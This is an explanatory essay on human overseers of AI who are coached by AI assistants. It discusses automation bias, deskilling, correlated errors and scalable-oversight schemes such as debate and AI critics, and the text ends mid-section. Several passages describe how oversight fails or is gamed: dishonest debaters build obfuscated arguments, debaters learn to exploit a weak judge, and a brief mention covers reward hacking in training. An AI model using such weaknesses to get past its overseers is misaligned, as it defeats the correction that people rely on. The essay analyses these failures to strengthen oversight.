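# When Human Overseers Are Trained and Coached by the AI They Oversee

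## What an overseer adds, and how coaching can take it away

Human oversight puts people in a position to notice when an AI system goes wrong and do something about it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone is given the job of monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. The European Union's AI Act makes this a legal duty for high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed many of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 14 of the Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the article's further requirement that overseers stay aware of the tendency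 towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

AI companies also need oversight because they use human ratings of their models' answers to train and evaluate the models, and these ratings get worse as the answers get harder to check. One response is to give the raters AI help. This is a form of *scalable oversight*, or amplified oversight, in which people, usually with AI help, supervise systems more capable than themselves.

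Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, hired people through the recruitment site Prolific to judge whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. Some raters also saw the work of an AI fact-checker, which had searched the web, picked out quotations and reached a verdict. In one version, raters saw only the verdict, a confidence level and a warning that the verdict could be wrong before they chose an answer.

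Without the fact-checker, raters were right on 75.1% of sentences on average, while the fact-checker alone was right on 87.7%. So a rater who copies the fact-checker will usually look better than one who judges independently. But the copied answers add nothing, because Google DeepMind already had the fact-checker's verdicts.

### Who checks whom

An *overseer* is a person whose judgment is supposed to catch and correct an AI system's errors. The *overseen model*, here Gemini, is the system whose outputs the overseer checks. The *assistant*, here the fact-checker, is the AI that advises or trains the overseer. *Coaching* is any suggestion, explanation or feedback the assistant gives, during the work or in training for it. A person can be an overseer without having the job title. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents (systems that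 carry out tasks of many steps with little direction) prompt their users to approve actions along the way, which makes every such user an overseer.

What the overseer brings is *independence*, the degree to which the overseer's errors are unrelated to those of the overseen model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats it as a property of a pair and not of a person. The same reviewer can be independent of one model and not of another, and can lose independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming a view. Ghanem writes b(x) for the probability that the model makes an error on case x, and t(x) for the probability that the checker misses an error there. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is then

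P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The rate of undetected errors is the model's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus a covariance term. The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors where the model tends to make them, and zero when the misses and errors are independent. If it is large enough, a checker with a respectable average miss rate can still be nearly useless against a particular model.

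The risk that coaching poses to the overseer's contribution depends partly on where the assistant comes from. The assistant may be the overseen model itself, as when a coding agent explains its own plan and then asks for approval. Code review can work the same way. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of Claude agents that comment on nearly every proposed code change at the company and leave approval to a human. heise online's *Anthropic relieves developers* notes that the product is aimed especially at AI-generated changes. When Claude wrote the change, the person approving it reads Claude's opinion of its own work. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect. That is impressive, but the figure covers only bugs that the agents raised, so it leaves out any bug that Claude wrote and then overlooked.

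The assistant may instead share a base model, or training data and methods, with the overseen model. Or it may be a separate system from another company, in which case one would hope its judgments are independent.

Two studies give reason to doubt that hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The models shared so many mistakes that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The three most correlated pairs each consisted of models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting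 as judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, even after allowing for their accuracy. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact numbers have presumably changed, but the trend that Goel and colleagues found gives little reason to think that models' mistakes have become more independent.

A different brand name on the assistant is therefore weak evidence that it is independent of the overseen model. When the overseen model gets something wrong, whatever caused the error may well lead a separate assistant to endorse it.

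### Deferring, losing skill and becoming alike

There are at least three different complaints about coached overseers, and people often make one of them with evidence for another.

One problem is that overseers defer in the moment, going along with the assistant when its verdict is wrong. The tendency behind this is *automation bias*, which means favouring a machine's answer and giving contrary evidence too little weight. It can lead to *over-reliance*, which means accepting wrong AI advice in cases the person would have judged correctly alone. Over-reliance is measured by comparing the accuracy of assisted and unassisted people on the same cases, all ones where the AI is wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) does this, counting the cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers judged correctly. The unassisted group is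 needed because some cases are hard enough that reviewers would have got them wrong without the bad advice.

When the assistant and the overseen model are different systems, either can be wrong. An assistant that correctly flags Gemini's mistake helps the overseer catch it. The *catch rate* is the share of the overseen model's errors that the overseer rejects, while over-reliance concerns the assistant's errors. In the worst case, the assistant vouches for a false answer, and an overseer who accepts it both misses the overseen model's error and over-relies on the assistant.

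Another complaint is *deskilling*, a lasting fall in unaided performance after a period of working with AI. Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test people without the AI and compare them with their earlier selves, or with similar people who never had it. They can't rely on performance with the AI running, because someone who always defers to the AI may still judge well without it, and the AI's help can hide a loss of skill.

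The remaining complaint is *homogenization*, in which different people's outputs or judgments become more alike. Testing overseers one at a time cannot reveal this, because each may be at least as accurate as before. The relevant measure is the correlation of errors between people, or how often two overseers miss the same case compared with what their separate error rates would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which many people consult a handful of models and in effect hold only a handful of opinions.

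One hospital study took all three kinds of measurement, and the results did not change together. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which medical novices in China trained to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. In the first, each of 336 novices had AI help only in training, only during diagnosis, in both phases or in neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 test scans.

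Novices who had the AI only in training later scored 71.0% without it, against 67.8% for those who never had it. But their errors also became slightly more alike. When the researchers combined their answers into three-person committees, the committees scored 6.4 percentage points below what independent errors would have produced, against 5.1 points for the novices with no AI. For novices who had the AI only while diagnosing, the shortfall was 2.3 points, and on the scans that the AI got wrong they went against it about two-thirds of the time. Most people would guess that advice at the moment of decision has the opposite effect. The result may be partly because the scan stayed in full view and the best performers won money. Still, it shows that we can't infer one of these effects from another.

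### One hundred cases

In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, a model answers 100 cases and gets 90 right. An unaided overseer correctly judges 75% of both the right and the wrong answers. With coaching, the same overseer accepts 97% of the right answers but catches only 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Unaided overseer | Coached overseer | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 90) | 67.5 | 87.3 | 90 |
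| Right answers rejected | 22.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Errors caught (of 10) | 7.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Errors let through | 2.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 90.3% | 90% |

Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, s the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and c the catch rate. Then

overall accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × c

errors let through, as a share of all cases = (1 − a) × (1 − c)

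For the coached overseer, the first line gives 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.903, and the second gives 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07.

Accuracy rose by more than 15 points while the number of errors getting through nearly tripled. This can happen because the catch rate has a weight of only 1 − a in the formula for overall accuracy, here one tenth. Losing 45 points of catch rate therefore lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, and accepting more of the right answers raises it by several times that amount. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the weight shrinks. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the weight is one hundredth, and an overseer could stop catching errors altogether without anyone noticing it in the accuracy figures.

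The coached overseer meets one common standard of success, *complementarity*, which means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. The pair scores 90.3%, compared with 75% for the overseer alone and 90% for the model alone. Gaube and colleagues rank such synergy as a more demanding goal for oversight than error detection, yet in this example the pair achieves it by 0.3 points while letting seven errors in ten through. Complementarity can also come from *hybridization*, which Jain and colleagues use in addition to coaching. It sends each case to the human or the AI, depending on which is expected to judge it better.

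The unaided overseer also makes mistakes, rejecting 22.5 of 90 good answers, which would be intolerable in many jobs. Coaching prevents 19.8 of those needless rejections but lets through 4.5 more errors, so it is the better choice as long as an escaped error does less than 4.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection (19.8 ÷ 4.5). That favors coaching for restaurant recommendations, but probably not for drug doses. The 30% is also a deliberately bad case. The reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* caught most of the AI's mistakes.

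In the example, the unaided overseer errs on 25% of cases whether the model is right or wrong, so the overseer's errors are independent of the model's. The coached overseer loses this independence, erring on 3% of cases where the model is right and 70% of cases where it is wrong. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio, the overseer's miss rate on the model's own errors divided by the miss rate on errors planted from some other source. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If the coached overseer still misses only 25% of the planted errors, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8.

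The table doesn't show why the catch rate fell. If the rate returns to 75% with the assistant off, the overseer was deferring to it, and a different screen might fix the problem. If the rate stays down, the overseer has lost skill, and removing the assistant will not restore that skill quickly.

### Adding more overseers

One remedy for a fallible overseer is to hire three and take a vote. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives the two conditions it needs: each voter must do better than chance, and the voters' errors must not be highly correlated.

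Suppose three unaided overseers each catch 75% of errors, independently of one another. The majority catches an error when all three do, or when exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

majority catch rate = c³ + 3c²(1 − c) = 0.422 + 0.422 = 84.4%

About 1.6 of the model's ten errors now get through, instead of 2.5. But if the three overseers all miss the same cases, the second and third votes repeat the first, and the panel catches 75%, the same as one overseer would for a third of the wages. For cases in between, let λ be the share of errors on which the three always reach the same verdict, and suppose they judge independently on the rest. The panel then catches λ × 75% + (1 − λ) × 84.4%, which is 79.7% when λ = ½.

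Real panels fall within that range even when no AI has coached them. Jain and colleagues had between five and six ratings per sentence from unassisted raters, and majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to only 80.6%. Five fully independent raters of that quality would have reached roughly 90%. Some sentences are hard for everybody, so raters make some of the same mistakes even without coaching. Coaching should therefore be judged by how much correlation it adds to what was already there.

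Survey statisticians have a formula for what correlation costs, and Kohli applies it to AI judges. If n voters have errors with an average pairwise correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

effective number of voters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. However large n becomes, the result never exceeds 1 ÷ r. At a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) works out, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters. Hiring does not get around this.

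Defenders of coaching can reasonably reply that it may make each overseer so much better that the lost diversity does not matter. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) treats group judgment as a trade-off between individual accuracy and diversity. In the example, coaching that makes all three overseers miss the same cases has to raise each one's catch rate from 75% to 84.4% just to keep the panel's catch rate the same.

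The coached overseers of the previous example are nowhere near that. They catch only 30% of errors, so they also fail Condorcet's other condition on the cases that matter, and voting then makes things worse. Three of them, judging independently, catch 21.6% of errors by majority, fewer than one of them alone. It would be more sensible to reject any answer to which even one overseer objects. With independent overseers this works rather well, since the panel catches 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of errors and wrongly rejects only 8.7% of the right answers. With overseers who all miss the same cases, the panel catches only 30% of errors, so homogenization removes the benefit of the stricter rule as well as the original protection.

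The manager can't detect the problem from the votes either. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimously wrong panel looks exactly like a unanimously right one. Three independent, unaided overseers would all approve a given error about 1.6% of the time, while three coached overseers who share their blind spots would all approve it 70% of the time. The manager would see the same three approvals in both cases.

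## The view that AI help makes stronger overseers

People who favour coaching can accept all of this and still question whether unaided oversight is a workable alternative. The unaided overseer in the examples above caught 75% of the model's errors, which is possible only when the work is within that person's ability. Someone who can't follow a proof makes mistakes that are independent of the model's, but will catch the proof's errors only by luck.

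*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can do without help. People can label a picture themselves. They may be unable to make a robot do a backflip, but they can tell whether it did one. For other tasks, some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to find, so people's ratings reward whatever looks right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem a "dependency trap": people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgment to be confident that the AI is still reliable there.

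On this view, the solution is to make overseers more capable, and only help from AI will keep pace with the models they oversee. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, says that language models will keep getting more intelligent and adds, "Human intelligence will not." Researchers have developed four main methods for giving overseers this help, and each depends on human judgment at a different point.

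### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a human expert, H, and a model, X, that at first answers at random. They then repeat a cycle:

1. H takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines these into an answer to the original question.
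4. X trains on the result, learning to give in one step the answer that H and the copies reached together.

The improved X makes H's team stronger, which gives X something better to imitate in the next cycle. In one example, H has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask one copy of X to compare costs, another to forecast use and a third to look for risks, then decide how much each consideration matters.

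The adviser is therefore the overseen model itself, which has learned from the same team's earlier work. For the scheme to work, H must choose good subquestions and combine the answers sensibly. The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X will do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues consider this a modest assumption, since X can learn even from a team that does 10% better.

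But a team can do better on average while H still relies on particular answers that H can't check. If a question needs three correct subanswers and X gets each right 98% of the time, independently, the team is right about 94% of the time (0.98³). If X then learns to answer those questions with 94% accuracy and the team moves on to questions one step harder, the team's accuracy falls to about 83%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this decline in their experiments, where the team was slightly less accurate on each level of question than X was on the level below.

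X nevertheless learned all five of their test tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break a question down, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions. However, a hand-written algorithm played the part of H, so although the experiments are good evidence that X can learn from such a team, they are no evidence that a person could lead one, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

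### Recursive reward modelling

In *reward modelling*, a user rates an AI agent's behaviour, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The predicted ratings then serve as the agent's score during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes repeating this process with a series of agents. The user rates the first agent, A₁, without help. A₁ then helps the user rate A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

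"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the hypothetical example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so AI assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user then rates the novel with the help of these reports. Each assistant has learned its own, easier task from the user's ratings.

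The user's judgment stays sound only if evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues think this is true of many tasks, but they note that a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to find. They would also ask the agent for an explanation, because they think explanations are usually easier to check.

The user must also divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant reports on plot holes, the next agent can fill the novel with them without lowering its score. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the division and another could look for gaps in it, so AI would help decide even what to check. They expect the user's share of the work to shrink with every round.

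### How trust passes from one system to the next

Leike and colleagues compare the reasoning behind their method to mathematical induction. A person can check the first system without help. If a person helped by a trustworthy system can always check the next one, then the second system is trustworthy, so the third is too, and this can continue to systems that nobody could have checked unaided. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification based on the same idea, in which a human and the current model together inspect the model whenever training changes it.

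A proof by induction needs a step that always holds, but nobody expects a code reviewer to be right every time. McAleese and colleagues give an example of insecure code that shows how an error could spread. The code is meant to keep users inside one folder by checking that each file's path begins with the folder's name. An attacker can get around this check with another folder whose name begins the same way.

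Suppose the first assistant doesn't recognize the flaw. The overseer trusts the assistant and approves the code, the reward model learns from the approval, and the second agent learns to write similar code. When that agent becomes the assistant in the next round, it will probably miss the flaw too, having learned the mistake from the overseer's own ratings.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether such mistakes pile up or die out. In a simple model, let x be the number of kinds of flaw that the current assistant overlooks. In each round the overseer corrects a share r of them, and training introduces n new ones:

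x in the next round = (1 − r) × x + n

As long as r is above zero, x settles at n ÷ r. If two new kinds of flaw appear each round, an overseer who corrects half of the accumulated kinds each round ends up with four, and one who corrects a tenth ends up with 20. If the overseer corrects none, x grows by two every round.

The assistant overlooks these flaws, so r depends on what the overseer can notice without it. The inductive argument therefore relies on the overseer's independence, which coaching may reduce. Leike and colleagues suggest using several agents at once, or training agents to search for inherited mistakes. Either could raise r if the extra agents have different blind spots, but the nine models Kohli compared mostly did not.

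### Debate

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The agents can be copies of the same model. They learn by self-play, as Go programs do, and each is rewarded for winning. This trains them to convince the judge, which Irving and colleagues admit sounds dangerous. They base their hope on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

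They illustrate it with a question that no judge could answer directly, such as how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. One agent, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the other agent, Bob, says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, about 100 splits narrow the dispute to a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, whereas a full count would cover more than 10³⁰ numbers.

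The judge has to be right about the last and smallest point of dispute, and has to follow the argument well enough to see that this point settles the original question. Counting primes divides neatly into smaller questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which researchers found in 2020 in arguments that don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can build a chain of reasoning so long and complicated that an honest opponent has no short, simple reply, even though the chain contains a mistake somewhere.

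Debate has one advantage over a single adviser, since an overseer can't defer to two advisers who disagree. But debate exposes an error only if one of the advisers detects it. When both are copies of the same model, a mistake built into that model may never come up.

The original experiment involved no people. The judge was a simple image classifier that identified a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a particular false answer in advance. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. This result may not carry over to debates in words, because the debaters here could only reveal real pixels, while a debater using words can make false statements.

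### Finding and training good judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, ask whether people are good enough judges, a question the experiment left out. They suspect that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, by correcting their biases and supplying reasoning they could follow but not come up with themselves. With weaker judges, debaters would learn to win by exploiting those biases, so the AI's help would make the judgment worse. Irving and Askell don't know which side of the threshold people are on, or whether the threshold is the same for every question.

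Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", using forecasting research as a model. Researchers in that field identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. They also found that brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or more. Irving and Askell would test whether skill at judging in one field carries over to another, and whether practice, peer review, formal training in argument or working in teams improves it. None of these methods needs an AI teacher, so judges could become more skilled without learning the overseen model's mistakes.

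The proposed experiments use people as debaters, often two experts arguing before a lay judge, with one expert assigned to lie. In an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, the judge sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realized it. Letting the judge ask questions fixed this in a second debate. This is a small anecdote, but it shows how a sound argument can lose for reasons unrelated to its quality.

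Experimenters also have to test judges on questions whose answers they already know, but developers want to use debate where nobody knows the answer. A superjudge would therefore have to earn trust on questions with known answers and then judge equally well on the rest.

### Critics

A trained critic is a simpler kind of assistant that points out flaws in another model's answer. The overseer then decides whether each flaw is real. This approach assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. The early case for critics came from two OpenAI experiments.

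Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model on contractors' written criticisms of summaries. They then gave contractors a long text and a summary of some aspect of it, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Contractors who also saw eight criticisms from the model listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, mostly by adopting the model's suggestions. They edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they adopted.

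To test whether contractors with help were finding real flaws or just making more false complaints, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Contractors with help found the intended flaw 45% of the time and those without help 27%, each give or take about five points. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from contractors with help valid, compared with 73% from those without. The model's suggestions helped these overseers catch more errors without making them noticeably less reliable, but even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

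People wrote the planted flaws, however, and an overseer's main job is to catch the model's own. In this study, the same model wrote the AI summaries and the critiques of them. With its help, contractors found something to criticize in those summaries 78% of the time, up from 54%, and gave them lower marks. Nobody had a full list of the real flaws, so the study has no catch rate for them. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the model could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to say what was wrong, and larger models showed no clear tendency to close this gap.

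McAleese and colleagues moved to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. To keep the bugs hard to find, they asked contractors to choose ones that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

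CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers, drawn from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critics also invented bugs far more often than people did, and an overseer who believes an invented bug will reject a good answer. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that caught more real bugs also invented more, since a critic that makes more claims will produce more of both.

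Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. But they were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so Jain and colleagues count the study as one in which the team failed to exceed the AI. The reviewers often removed false alarms by deleting comments, but they added comments less often and caught few problems that CriticGPT had missed.

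In a further test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training data that a human rater had already marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison favors CriticGPT because people seem to have reviewed only the answers it flagged, and some may have accepted a mistaken critique. Still, these effects are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and human raters had already missed the errors that CriticGPT found.

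Neither main test set measures independence. People had created the bugs in one, and a person had already caught every bug in the other, so both lacked the errors that ChatGPT tends to make and people tend to overlook. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the study also started from the same trained model. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones.

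### Later results

Bowman and others reported in 2022 that people chatting with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone, though Recchia and colleagues attribute part of that gain to what the people already knew. Several later tests, including Jain and colleagues' experiments with a fact-checking assistant, had mixed results.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive results for debate come from experiments in which the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. In this artificial situation, the debaters help simply by quoting the source, but an overseer who already has the code or document needs help judging it.

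Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that judges do worse with a consultant than with a debate when researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. But a real assistant would presumably be right more than half the time, so the comparison makes debate look better than it should.

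Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. Their judges were weaker AI models that could see the whole problem. One model proposed and defended its own solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

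The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement. If this holds for people, a single good critique may help nearly as much as a full debate, but only if the overseer keeps checking.

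The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

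With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser who argued for the wrong statement half the time, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. So debate corrected mistaken beliefs where a single adviser did not, but it left people only a little above the 50% they would get by guessing between two statements. Groups of judges who used weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

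AI judges gained less consistently. In one setting GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Before reading any of the debate, both were far more accurate than the human judges. Defenders of coaching can say this gap is why people need help, but it's also a reason to doubt that the help they got was enough.

### Learning from machines that play better

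An AI can also teach overseers to judge better later without its help. Novices studied by He and colleagues did so after training with AI. The record is much longer in board games, where the best players have studied with superhuman programs for years.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves, so the players were doing more than memorizing the programs' openings. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, showed four chess grandmasters a set of positions that illustrated ideas from the program AlphaZero. All four then did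 better on new positions of the same kind, but the sample was very small.

Go is about as good a case for learning from AI as anyone could design. Irving and colleagues observe that even a beginner can tell who won by counting the score, without understanding any of the moves. A program's advice has therefore held up over millions of games with a definite result, and a player who picks up a bad habit from it will start losing.

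Shin and colleagues also used a Go program to grade the human moves. That is reasonable in Go, where the program's wins show that it picks good moves. A company that graded its trainee overseers by how often they agreed with the AI that taught them would have no similar evidence that the AI's judgments were right, and it would count every mistake they copied from the AI as progress.

### What laboratories do now

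Developers have adopted parts of these methods, but often without the coached human judge who is central to them. Elasky and colleagues describe how, in areas such as creative writing and experimental design, developers train models on ratings from human experts, other models or both. Ratings from models are cheaper, but they can be poor and easy to exploit. To address this, developers often bring people back to write the scoring rules and select the data.

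Researchers have begun using debate to train models as well as to help judges. Carro and colleagues cite work by Kenton and others (2026) in which debate training led to less *reward hacking* (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. They also cite a study by Wells and others (2026) in which a weaker AI judge's verdicts helped train better mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

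In more routine checking, such as Anthropic's code review and Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, the AI does much of the work before a person gives an opinion. Leike and colleagues expected much the same when they wrote that users would leave more of the details to automated systems as they came to trust them.

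## The view that a coached overseer stops being a check

Critics of coaching see that growing trust as the problem. An overseer with AI help may make better decisions today, they argue, but the overseer's approval becomes worth less as evidence. Their argument has four premises:

1. People who rarely judge cases without help lose practice, and eventually the ability to judge.
2. People watch a system less closely when it is usually right.
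3. Advice supplies the terms in which an overseer sees a case, so the overseer tends to miss whatever the advice leaves out.
4. Developers train later systems on coached overseers' judgments, so those systems learn to make the errors that overseers let through.

The conclusion is that approval by such a person adds little information about whether the system is right.

"Little information" can be given an exact meaning. If s is again the share of right answers that the overseer accepts and c the catch rate, then

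odds that an approved answer is right = odds before approval × s ÷ (1 − c)

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the odds that an answer was right were 9 to 1 before approval. The unaided overseer's approval tripled those odds, so 96.4% of approved answers were right. The coached overseer's approval multiplied the original odds by less than 1.4, so 92.6% were right, barely more than the 90% the model got right without any overseer.

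The coached overseer's objections, however, are more often correct than the unaided overseer's. More than half of the answers the coached overseer rejected were wrong, compared with a quarter of those the unaided overseer rejected. The critics' argument is therefore about approvals, which matter a great deal in practice because an agent usually needs one to go ahead.

### Losing practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, explained that automation leaves operators unprepared to take over because their daily work no longer exercises the skills they would need.

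An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control. Operators also take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

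Bainbridge thought that diagnosis and judgment also depend on practice. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching can't replace this. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If AI oversight works the same way, the damage will be slow to appear. Today's senior code reviewers learned to review without AI, so their performance may be a poor guide to how well recruits who have only reviewed with AI will do.

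Advice from a computer doesn't solve the problem, because an operator who follows it gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it. A fluent AI explanation may have the same drawback.

Bainbridge also made an argument unrelated to lost skill. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Supporters of coaching start from much the same point and conclude that overseers need AI help. Bainbridge did not oppose help from computers, and much of her paper is about how they could assist operators without leaving them unable to cope.

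Her examples come from control rooms, where part of the skill is physical timing, and the ability to judge a scan or a paragraph may not fade in the same way. The best-known direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, where researchers compared how well doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it.

### Paying less attention

An overseer can keep every skill and still miss an error by not looking. Bainbridge cited studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention. But people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

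Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later experiments and proposed a different mechanism. They found that complacency appears when people handle several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, overseers miss failures less because they are bored than because they shift their attention to work that seems to need it more. That is often sensible, but it means they are not watching the system when it fails.

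Automation bias has been traced to attentional processes similar to those behind complacency. It leads to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, which is another reason not to expect much from adding overseers.

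Attention can lapse on the first afternoon, long before any skill fades, and may return when the workload drops. According to Ghanem, the experts in this research became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey also attribute complacency and bias to the person, the situation and the automation together, so their review gives no reason to expect the same loss of attention in every job.

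### Seeing the case in the system's terms

Correct advice can still distort a decision. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must weigh the risk of a new offence against the defendant's liberty. A risk score may improve the judge's estimate of that risk and still make the decision worse, if it leads the judge to give risk too much weight.

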